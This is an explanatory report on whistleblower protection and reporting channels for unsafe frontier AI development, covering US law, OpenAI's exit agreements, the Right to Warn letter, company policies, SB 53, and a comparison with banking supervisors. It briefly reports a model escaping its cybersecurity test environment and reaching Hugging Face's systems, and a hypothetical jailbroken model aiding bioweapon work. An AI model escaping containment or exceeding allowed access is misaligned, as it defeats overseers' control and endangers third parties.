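# Whistleblowing channels for unsafe AI development and their conflicts of interest

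## Why is unsafe AI development hard to report?

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation by someone who works there or used to. Whistleblowers can seldom fix the problem themselves, but they know things that outsiders don't. In companies that build the most capable AI systems, called "frontier" models, this can include what a model did in safety tests, how long the tests ran, and which objections managers overruled. Much of this information never leaves the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and counted whistleblower protection among the remedies.

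A worker with such knowledge can report it in three ways. Internal channels are inside the company, such as a manager, a hotline or a board committee. External channels lead to a public authority, such as a regulator or a state's attorney general. Fortune reported that former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked California's attorney general to protect the company's nonprofit mission from its for-profit plans. Public disclosure means giving the information to the press or the public. In 2018, Christopher Wylie told journalists how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) counts him among the few technology workers who have risked liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

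The routes can overlap (the appeal to the attorney general was also an open letter), but the law treats them differently. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, LawAI's guide for lawmakers, California's general whistleblower statute covers reports to a government agency or inside the company, so it does not cover a call to a newspaper.

The recipient body is the person, office or authority that receives the report, and its other tasks are harder than receiving it. A worried worker must be able to find a way to reach it, and that route must be secure enough for company secrets. The body must protect the reporter from retaliation, meaning punishment such as dismissal, demotion, harassment or loss of equity. It must then assess the claim, which in AI requires people who can read a technical evaluation, and act on it, which requires power over the company. Finally, it must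 reply to the reporter, because a worker who hears nothing cannot tell whether the report is being investigated or has been discarded, and so cannot judge when to try another route.

Whether employees who raise concerns are protected is especially hard to check from outside. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited an unrelated accusation of sex discrimination against her, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can her former colleagues, who have to decide whether to raise the next concern.

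### Dangerous but legal

Whistleblower law developed around a simple case in which an employee sees the employer break the law, tells the authorities, and loses the job for it. The law makes the report a protected disclosure, which the employer may not punish. A worker whom the employer punishes anyway can sue, or complain to an agency, to seek compensation or get the job back. The usual test is reasonable belief, so the law also protects a worker who had good grounds but was mistaken.

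No general federal statute in the United States protects whistleblowers at private companies. LawAI describes a patchwork, with one act for railway workers, another for food companies, and state laws on top. California matters most for AI because most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code is strong and protects reports of a breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation, but it doesn't cover reports of unsafe practices that break no law.

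Suppose a company's in-house tests show that a model, after a little "jailbreaking" (coaxing it past its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a bioweapon. The company releases it anyway, in this example from LawAI. Unless some rule forbade the release, a tester who tells the government about it has not reported anything illegal, so Section 1102.5 does not apply. California's SB 53, a later law on frontier models, now covers some of these cases, but only for the gravest risks.

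Unsafe AI development is hard to report because a worker's protection depends on whether the conduct is illegal, even though it matters more whether it is dangerous. In an industry like rail, regulators have had a long time to write safety rules, so most dangerous conduct is also illegal, and a worker who sees failing brakes can usually cite a rule about brakes. Legislators have written few such rules for frontier AI, so a worker may see something dangerous that breaks no law and have no protection for reporting it.

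Illinois protects any employee who reports, in good faith, a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state that protects such reports, but Illinois does too. A similar standard protects federal government employees. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend the same standard to AI workers across the country.

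Even a danger standard is hard to apply to AI, because the harm is usually a probability. Someone who reports a model has a test score and an argument about what that score would mean once the model is in use, rather than an event they can point to, such as a chemical leak. Competent people will disagree about that argument. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts differ on how likely the severe risks are and that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science.

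Unsafe AI development is hard to report partly because a warning is useful before an incident, when an employee has only a forecast to offer. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body beforehand, and they conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

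Evidence of unsafe development, such as a test result or a description of how a model works, may well be a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is secret and that a company takes reasonable care to keep secret. An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity for disclosure to an official or a lawyer, but LawAI explains that the disclosure must be in confidence and made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". This second statute therefore has the same gap as before, and the tester in the bioweapon example would lack both protection against dismissal and immunity for disclosing the document that proves their claim.

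Katyal treats whistleblowing as a counterweight to this secrecy, since proprietary algorithms are otherwise hard to scrutinize. That seems right but incomplete, because some of the secrecy has a decent reason behind it. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring the right employee. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help someone else reproduce it. Because a leak to the press may itself be hazardous, a working external channel is more valuable in AI than in most industries, where a leak harms the company and informs the public.

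### The OpenAI exit agreements

A company can also use contracts to restrict the routes for reporting. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that "vests", or is earned, over time. In a letter in its exit papers, OpenAI (2024) told departing staff with vested equity to sign a general release within 60 days to keep that equity.

In the release, the employee gave up all legal claims against OpenAI that a person can sign away, including claims of retaliation and of "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)". The employee also promised never to disclose the terms, except to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and not to make disparaging statements to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. In return, the employee kept the equity already earned and got no other money. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and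 recover its legal fees. Disputes over the terms went to private arbitration.

Kelsey Piper of Vox made the arrangement public in May 2024. In the passage of her report that Willison reproduces, she described a lifelong ban on criticism under which even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation. This explained why people who left OpenAI said so little about it, which had puzzled observers. By August of that year, nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left, according to a count by one of them reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

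Daniel Kokotajlo, who made that count, had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He resigned in 2024 and refused to sign, at a cost that TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put at approximately $2 million in equity. In a discussion started by the user simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Even after refusing, he still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined.

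OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity", in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He also wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have. Gizmodo then reported on documents, leaked to Vox, in which Altman and other senior executives had signed terms that put departing employees' equity at risk. Altman may have signed without reading the clause, but his signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to believe. On 23 May the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released past employees from the promise "unless the nondisparagement provision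 was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A spokesperson said of the old language, "It doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be," in a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, no one lost shares because of the threat, but it could still keep people silent. LawAI observes that a nondisclosure agreement can deter a whistleblower even when a court might well refuse to enforce it, and few people will risk most of their family's wealth on a judge's view of public policy. Press coverage ended the practice before any regulator or court had ruled. Members of Congress Warren and Trahan (2024) raised the clauses afterwards in a letter to Altman.

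One paragraph of the release left employees free to give information to any state or federal agency, so the external channel formally stayed open, although employees waived any money an agency might recover on their behalf. This exception was of some use for reporting discrimination or unpaid wages, but much less for reporting a reckless yet lawful decision about a model, because it was hard to name an agency with authority over the decision. This is a jurisdictional gap, in which no recipient body has the legal power to investigate or stop a harmful practice.

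### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about the risks of their systems but have financial reasons to avoid oversight. The companies have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help because it concerns illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

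Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. Most of the current employees signed anonymously, including all four at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name.

They asked the companies to accept four commitments:

- no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and no punishment of such criticism through a person's vested economic benefits;
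- a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with expertise;
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns with those bodies or in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the contentious one because it in effect permits people to leak confidential information. But the signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, and should never release confidential information needlessly. Public disclosure is the fallback, and how often people need it depends on how well the other routes work.

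The letter names no model, incident or particular unsafe decision, so a sceptical reader will fairly ask the question in the title of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* But the vagueness is poor evidence of whether there was something specific to report, because people who still owe a company confidentiality would write a vague letter either way.

### When the recipient has something to lose

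OpenAI replied the same day in a statement to Android Authority (2024), citing channels that employees already had, including an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee. These channels were internal, so they did not address the signatories' complaint that they could speak only to the company.

A recipient's conflict of interest is clearest when the report accuses the recipient itself. The wider problem, which could be called supervisor conflict, is that a recipient body may have an interest in not finding fault, either because the report concerns its own conduct or because it concerns a firm that the body depends on or promotes. A body with such a conflict may still handle a report well, but if it finds nothing wrong, the reporter cannot tell whether it judged the evidence soundly or reached the conclusion that suited it.

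News outlets can also have a financial conflict of interest. TIME disclosed at the end of its profile of Kokotajlo that it had a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, which gave the company access to the magazine's archives. The profile is sympathetic to Kokotajlo, so there is no sign that the deal softened it, but a worker deciding which newsroom to trust with a document about OpenAI would want to know about such an agreement.

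The recipient of a report can also depend on the accused developer for access to its models. The independent experts whom the Right to Warn signatories had in mind need to see unreleased models to keep their expertise current, and the developer usually decides who sees them. An outside testing group that passed a worker's warning to the authorities might not be invited back. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbors" that would protect outside evaluators from some consequences of unwelcome findings, but these would not by themselves oblige a company to keep inviting them.

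Public bodies take no fees from AI developers for hearing a complaint, but some have the job of helping the industry grow. LawAI suggested that reports might naturally go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Department of Commerce that was then responsible for gathering safety information from frontier developers. The bureau polices exports and has experience with sensitive technology, but the department above it exists largely to promote American business and would not welcome a finding that a leading American company had built something dangerous.

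The last conflict arises when a report questions the recipient's own past decisions. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, signed the exit letter in the papers from the company. An employee who thought the terms improper and complained to the legal department would have been asking its head to find fault with a document he had signed. After the terms became public, Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress they had caused. Even a regulator independent of the company would face the same conflict if it had examined and cleared a model and a worker later reported that the clearance was a mistake.

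## Can a company's own channel handle a report against the company?

Most people who find something wrong at work tell their employer first. Three quarters of the people who successfully blew the whistle to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had done so, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI workers. AIWI expects the share in AI to be at least as high, because regulators know so much less than the companies do. Internal channels will therefore probably receive most warnings about unsafe AI development, including warnings about the people who run those channels.

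An internal channel can work well when managers don't know about a problem and would want to fix it. The hard case is a report about something that managers knew about and chose to do.

### A report's path through OpenAI

Of the frontier developers, OpenAI publishes the fullest account of its internal reporting channel. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sorts reports into two kinds. "Misconduct" is mainly a breach of law, regulation or company policy. An "AI safety concern" is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, third parties or society.

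Someone reporting misconduct at OpenAI can go to a manager, HR, the legal department or Compliance, or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that Compliance manages. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to an investigating team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigators gather documents, interview the people involved and work out whether anyone broke a rule. They take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances.

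OpenAI handles safety concerns through a lighter process than misconduct reports, which it states is not a formal investigation. Compliance works with subject-matter experts to check whether the right decision makers have made, or are making, the decision with enough information. If so, the matter can end there. Otherwise, Compliance may take it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to tell the reporter when the review is over, but sets the two-day and 30-day targets only for misconduct reports.

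In LawAI's bioweapon example, if the executives who approved the release had read the alarming test results, reviewers can conclude that the right people decided with full information and close the case without judging whether the decision was reckless. OpenAI has a fair reason for this design, since safety staff often disagree in good faith and a process that reopened every lost argument would be unusable. But it fails the worker who most needs someone else to examine the decision.

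Some reports are hard to sort into OpenAI's categories. The company lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern, but it treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A reporter will seldom know whether a breach was intentional, and Compliance won't know until someone has investigated.

OpenAI shares a reporter's name only with people who need to know it, and says it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anyone. It also promises to seek the reporter's explicit consent before sharing their identity more widely, unless the law requires disclosure, but this promise appears only in an appendix for the European Union.

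### Lawyers and accused executives

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's earlier channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond for the company if a dispute followed. A company lawyer's client is the company, so although a worker may feel that they are confiding in a lawyer, that lawyer must act in the employer's interest and need not pass the complaint to the government.

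Attorney-client privilege makes this worse because a court will not normally force a client, here the employer, to reveal confidential discussions with its lawyers. A worker who later sues for retaliation might therefore be unable to obtain records of how the company handled their report. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't invoke privilege in this way.

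OpenAI's new policy puts Compliance in charge of coordination, which AIWI considers a partial fix. The company does not explain how independent Compliance is from the legal department or executives. On the web page that introduces the policy, OpenAI (2026) still lists Legal among the teams that handle reports of legal or policy violations.

At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the conflict of interest involves the executive who receives reports. The company's published policy covers reports of suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing severe risks from its models. These reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI described the arrangement in December 2025. Reports about the officer's own behaviour go to Anthropic's president.

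That exception deals with the obvious conflict but leaves a more common one. If the officer's job is to make the company follow the policy, almost any finding that it has not done so reflects badly on the officer, whether or not the report names him. The president is also part of the same management. The arrangement does have an advantage, because one executive with clear responsibility for risk can get a breach fixed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published risk policies of twelve companies and found that only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

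A channel for reporting breaches of a company's own policy also covers only what the company has promised. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. Once a company deletes a promise, workers can no longer use the channel to report a breach of it. According to AIWI, Anthropic handles other kinds of wrongdoing under policies it had not published.

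### The process that SB 53 requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a legal minimum for the internal channels of every "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the act's transparency rules, or that its activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from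 a single incident of certain kinds.

The company must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and any action it has taken. Since the reporter may be anonymous, this requires a system that carries messages both ways. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company's duty to share the quarterly material "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". This gives the reporter limited protection, because the clause doesn't forbid the company to share the material with the accused anyway. It also doesn't expressly stop the accused from running the hotline, choosing the investigator or deciding the outcome. AIWI counts a separate escalation process for reports about senior leaders among the act's requirements, but the statute contains only this exception.

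A company that let its general counsel handle a complaint about the general counsel would have to argue that the process was still "reasonable", which the act does not define. An open standard can fit companies of different sizes and become stricter as practice improves, but workers cannot know what it requires until someone tests it, probably in court. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for breaches of the act's transparency chapter, but those penalties do not cover the internal process, because legislators put it in the Labor Code.

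The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticises this vagueness in a separate analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It argues that workers may stay silent if the in-house legal team or an executive they might accuse runs the channel. It also objects that the act sets no confidentiality procedure and does not expressly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

A company may be able to identify the reporter easily. If it opens the channel only to covered employees, it has fewer people to suspect. Suppose that 60 people qualify and a report describes a flaw in a biology test that five of them ran. The company could then guess who wrote it without any metadata. The reporter could leave out the details, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. The quarterly sharing of reports is valuable for oversight, but it exposes them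 to more people who might recognise the author.

Letting all staff use the channel would help. OpenAI's policy does not restrict its channel to covered employees, and AIWI urges other companies to do the same. The policy also covers contractors, whom legislators removed from SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The Institute for Law & AI considers their exclusion a serious gap because companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

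A worker whom the company identifies may also lack the act's protection against retaliation. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but a retaliation claim requires reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies must have the channel, because the definition of a large frontier developer depends on training compute, which the act does not require companies to publish. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), published the same month, lists Google, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as developers governed by Californian and European rules, but does not say which of them are large.

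### The campaign to publish the policies

A worker can weigh these conflicts in advance only if the company explains how its channel works. In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 signatories began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German association that hosts AIWI, said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published theirs. OpenAI had published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements.

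The campaign's open call, AIWI's *AI Companies*, defines two levels of disclosure above a bare statement that a policy exists:

- Level 1 is the policy itself, including who may report, who investigates, how long each step takes, how the reporter can appeal and what guarantees the channel's independence.
- Level 2 is evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of reporters who later left the company.

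Both levels measure openness, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show its channel works badly. The request is not unusual. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

Since the campaign began, Anthropic has published a partial policy, in December 2025, and OpenAI has expanded its own to 13 pages, in January 2026. AIWI found that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, although OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI also described Anthropic as the first company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems generous, since California's governor had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one company, which it does not name,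 answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

OpenAI's new whistleblowing policy still has gaps. AIWI found no commitment to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires, and no way to appeal. OpenAI may provide these in practice, but its employees can't tell from the policy.

The other large developers disclose much less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed only fragments of their whistleblowing policies. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that the code of conduct of Alphabet, Google's parent company, covers DeepMind's staff. Meta mentions a whistleblowing policy in its code of conduct and offers an integrity line. In the institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said that it had a policy, kept it private and applied it only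 to its own employees.

Google may have improved since then. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, praised the company's transparency about its whistleblower policy in an interview with Fortune (2025) that December. Yet a month later, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published their policies. The two groups may have been judging different things, since a company can describe its policy in a survey without publishing it.

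Neither group rates Microsoft. The company has an internal AI ethics committee, AETHER, that advises its leadership, but employees may not be able to file complaints with it.

No company in AIWI's ratings has reached Level 2. Anthropic has come closest. It has publicly committed to monitoring its whistleblowing system and having it reviewed, and AIWI reports that Anthropic has informally shared some information about how staff use the system. Without published figures on how staff use these systems, outsiders can compare what the companies promise but not how they treat people who report.

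### Board committees, hotlines and ethics boards

One remedy is to send reports to a committee of the board of directors. Directors can overrule or replace senior executives, which Compliance can't do, but they often work part-time and depend on management for information. At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the Safety and Security Committee, and AIWI found no direct route to the committee for a reporter who disagrees with that decision. The quarterly sharing under SB 53 doesn't depend on Compliance's decision, since it covers the reports themselves, but it could come too late for a concern about a release planned for the following week.

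A committee also can't help if the company acts without consulting it. Warren and Trahan recount that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, but changed its account after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle and the press took an interest.

Anthropic uses an outside company, NAVEX, to take anonymous reports. An outside operator can keep the reporter's identity from the employer and hold a record that managers can't quietly delete. But the operator passes each report to a recipient the company has chosen, and the company still investigates and decides, so the judgement is no more independent than it would be with an internal channel.

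*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) considers using such a board as a contact point for whistleblowers. The board could take a case to the directors' risk committee, and it could advise the whistleblower on finding a lawyer or even on going to the press or a government agency. It would be more trustworthy than other parts of the company if it were independent of management. The whistleblower could also show it sensitive material with less risk of a harmful leak, because the board would belong to the company or have a contract with it.

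An ethics board's tie to the company is also its weakness. Schuett and colleagues note that such a board usually cannot force the directors to act, and the record of these boards is poor. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A mass resignation at least alerts the public, and a compliance officer whose salary depends on the company would find it harder to resign in protest. Schuett and colleagues call the whistleblower role "very promising" but warn that it could easily make things worse. Staff would have to know and trust the board, and at least one member would need experience with whistleblowers.

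These remedies fix different parts of the process, so a company could reasonably combine them. An outside operator could take the report and send it directly to directors outside management, and an independent expert could explain the technical evidence to them. Few companies document such an arrangement. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors in risk management. The scores are based on written commitments, however, so some companies may do more than the scores show.

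### Whether to report inside first

Internal reporting has strong advantages when the company is willing to listen. A manager can delay a release the same day an employee reports a worrying test result, while an outside authority would first have to work out what the test measured. Colleagues know how the model was trained and whether an odd result is a bug. Details of a dangerous capability also stay with people who already have access to them.

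Some evidence suggests that companies benefit too. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This may only show that staff speak up more at well-run firms, but it is evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company.

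One argument against relying on a company's own channel is the risk of retaliation. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. Much of this is expected, because most people report internally first, and an employer cannot punish a report it doesn't know about. Three quarters of successful whistleblowers reported internally first, and if that share held for all whistleblowers, the 95% figure would still imply roughly six times the risk of retaliation for those who did. This estimate is very rough, because people who win awards are not a fair sample of everyone who reports.

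Based on such figures, the National Whistleblower Center advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by lawyers. Its head, Stephen Kohn, represents SEC whistleblowers for a living, so he has an interest in where people take their reports. But AI workers have voiced similar fears. One told AIWI that they expected subtle, indirect consequences for using the official channel, rather than dismissal. Such consequences would be hard to prove under any policy.

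AIWI also studied six AI and technology cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. In all six, the worker tried internal channels before going outside the company, and the company eventually made some change. These cases can't show how often internal reporting fails, because a worker whose manager fixes the problem rarely becomes a named whistleblower.

AIWI advises workers to consider how likely it is that senior managers are unaware of the problem, and to see an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious. Whether managers already know seems the right test. A worker who finds a flaw that nobody else noticed should usually tell a colleague at once. If managers saw the same results and released the model anyway, the worker has much less to gain from telling them again, and neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's policy requires workers to do so before they go to an outside authority.

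## How do financial supervisors divide whistleblower reports between them?

A worker who reports outside the company has to choose an authority. In banking, the right one can depend on the bank's size and the kind of rule it broke. The euro area and the United Kingdom each have two supervisors that receive reports about the same industry. The euro area divides the reports mainly by firm, and the UK mainly by subject. In the United States, the choice of authority also affects how strongly the law protects the worker.

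### Large and small banks in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the banks it classes as "significant", and national supervisors look after the others. A bank can qualify by having more than €30 billion in assets. It can also qualify through its weight in the national economy, with assets above €5 billion and a fifth of GDP, which is why the ECB now counts Revolut's European holding company as significant. In November 2025 there were 112 significant banking groups and 2,139 smaller institutions, according to the ECB's *Annual Report on whistleblowing activities in the SSM in 2025*. (The SSM, or Single Supervisory Mechanism, is the system that joins the ECB to the national supervisors.)

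The European Central Bank (ECB) assesses reports about significant banks, which employees can identify from a list it publishes. National supervisors assess reports about smaller banks, unless the bank may have broken one of the ECB's own regulations or decisions. When an authority forwards a report about a smaller bank, it leaves out the reporter's identity unless the reporter agrees to share it, according to the rule reproduced in Better Regulation, a legal database.

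The scheme covers only prudential rules, which exist to keep banks solvent. They govern how much capital a bank holds, how it manages risk and who is fit to run it. Whistleblowers may also report a national supervisor or the ECB itself for breaking these rules. Complaints about consumer protection or money laundering go through other channels, even when they concern the same bank.

According to the ECB's *Whistleblowing* page, whistleblowers report through an online form in any official EU language. They can attach documents and do not have to give their name. The ECB advises against using an employer's device or network, and reminds anonymous reporters to remove their names from file properties. It says that EQS Group, the outside company that runs the platform, cannot see what people submit.

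The reporter then receives a report number and chooses a password, which together open a secure inbox. There they can check the report's status and answer the ECB's questions without revealing who they are. The ECB cannot restore access if the reporter loses either the number or the password. The inbox may be an anonymous reporter's only way to communicate with the ECB, so losing access could end an investigation that needs further documents from them.

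Next, an expert team checks whether the report is relevant to the ECB or a national supervisor. A 2014 notification on file with the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, describes how this worked when the scheme began. The team could consult colleagues about the facts but could not give them personal data about the reporter or the accused. It then sent a note on its findings to the responsible department or national supervisor. Today, reports about a significant bank go to the Joint Supervisory Team that oversees it, which decides what to do.

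The ECB gives the example of a bank that lends at a discount to clients connected to its board members. If someone reports this with good evidence, supervisors may ask the bank for information and then review its lending policies, credit committee and internal controls. They could then impose requirements on the bank, reconsider whether the board members are suitable or start sanction proceedings. The ECB reserves the right not to follow up unsubstantiated allegations.

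Professional secrecy rules forbid the ECB from telling the reporter which of these things happened, and it publishes only anonymised totals each year. There is a good reason for secrecy in banking, since news that a supervisor had found a bank was short of capital could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

### What the ECB receives

The ECB received 416 whistleblowing reports in 2025, compared with 421 in 2024 and 355 in 2023. Of the 2025 reports, 165 alleged breaches of the relevant EU law. The ECB considered 155 of these to be within its own remit and ten within that of national supervisors. The other 251 reports (60%) mainly concerned matters outside the scheme, such as consumer protection.

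The ECB counted 592 prudential reports for the year, 439 at national supervisors and 153 at the ECB (slightly fewer than in its other report). It credits each report to the authority that made the final assessment, even if another authority received it first. National supervisors shared 100 reports with the ECB for assessment, and the ECB shared 12 with them. If the ECB applied its counting rule throughout, about two thirds of the reports credited to it went to a national supervisor first.

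The ECB's own figures are evidence against its conclusion that people who want to report can generally find the right channel, although the evidence may be weaker than it looks. In 55% of the prudential reports, the informant appeared to have no access to the bank's internal information. Customers probably sent many of the misdirected reports too, and a bank's own staff may choose the right channel more often. The ECB doesn't publish the figures needed to check this.

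Where supervisors did follow up, they mostly gathered information. The ECB's breakdown of its investigatory actions for 2025 is:

| Action | Share |
|---|---|
| Internal assessment using documents already held | 38% |
| Request to the bank for documents or explanations | 35% |
| Request for an internal audit or on-site inspection | 24% |
| Interview of the accused | 3% |

Across the ECB and the national supervisors, 82% of follow-up measures were investigations, 16% were supervisory measures and 2% were enforcement or sanction proceedings. These percentages count measures, not reports, so they cannot be used to work out how many reports led to no action. A supervisor can make a bank fix its controls without fining it, so the 2% is not necessarily a sign of weakness.

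### Soundness and conduct in the UK

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of about 1,300 banks, insurers and other large financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how nearly 35,000 businesses behave towards customers and markets. They regulate many of the same firms. The FCA takes reports about both soundness and conduct at firms that only it regulates.

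Workers can report to either supervisor without telling their employer first. The Bank of England encourages them to try the firm's own channel unless that isn't viable or has already failed, but it also accepts reports made at the same time as an internal one.

When the PRA receives a report about a firm that the FCA also regulates, its policy is to share the information with the FCA's whistleblowing team. The FCA's commitment is looser. Its *Whistleblowing* page states that the FCA may share a report with other regulators if it considers this appropriate, and may suggest that the worker report to them separately. An agreement between the two bodies lets them exchange information.

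The Bank of England and the FCA both try to keep the reporter's name inside a small team. The Bank's whistleblowing team removes anything that could identify the reporter before showing the case to supervisors. It never confirms to outsiders that a whistleblower exists, and discloses their identity only with consent or where the law requires it. The FCA's whistleblowing team writes an anonymised intelligence report and passes it to the specialists for that firm or activity, who investigate. When the FCA shares the information with another organisation, it does not disclose that a whistleblower supplied it unless the law requires this, according to its *Legal advice and whistleblowing* page.

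This protects the reporter but slows the investigation. A supervisor who doesn't understand a spreadsheet has to ask the whistleblowing team, which asks the worker and passes the answer back. The details of a report can still reveal who wrote it, so the FCA may ask the worker how to approach the firm without putting the worker at risk.

People who report to UK supervisors can expect somewhat more feedback than those who write to the ECB. The FCA sends them a letter when it closes the case, though financial services law prevents it from sharing confidential details of its supervision or enforcement work. The Bank of England tries to keep people updated but may be unable to discuss what it did.

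The division also affects workers' legal protection. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker who suffers for reporting can seek a remedy at an employment tribunal. To qualify after reporting to one of these supervisors, the worker must reasonably believe that the matter is within its remit and that the information is substantially true. A worker who reports mis-selling to the wrong supervisor should therefore keep this protection if the mistake was honest and reasonable, but might lose it through carelessness.

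### Who does the sorting?

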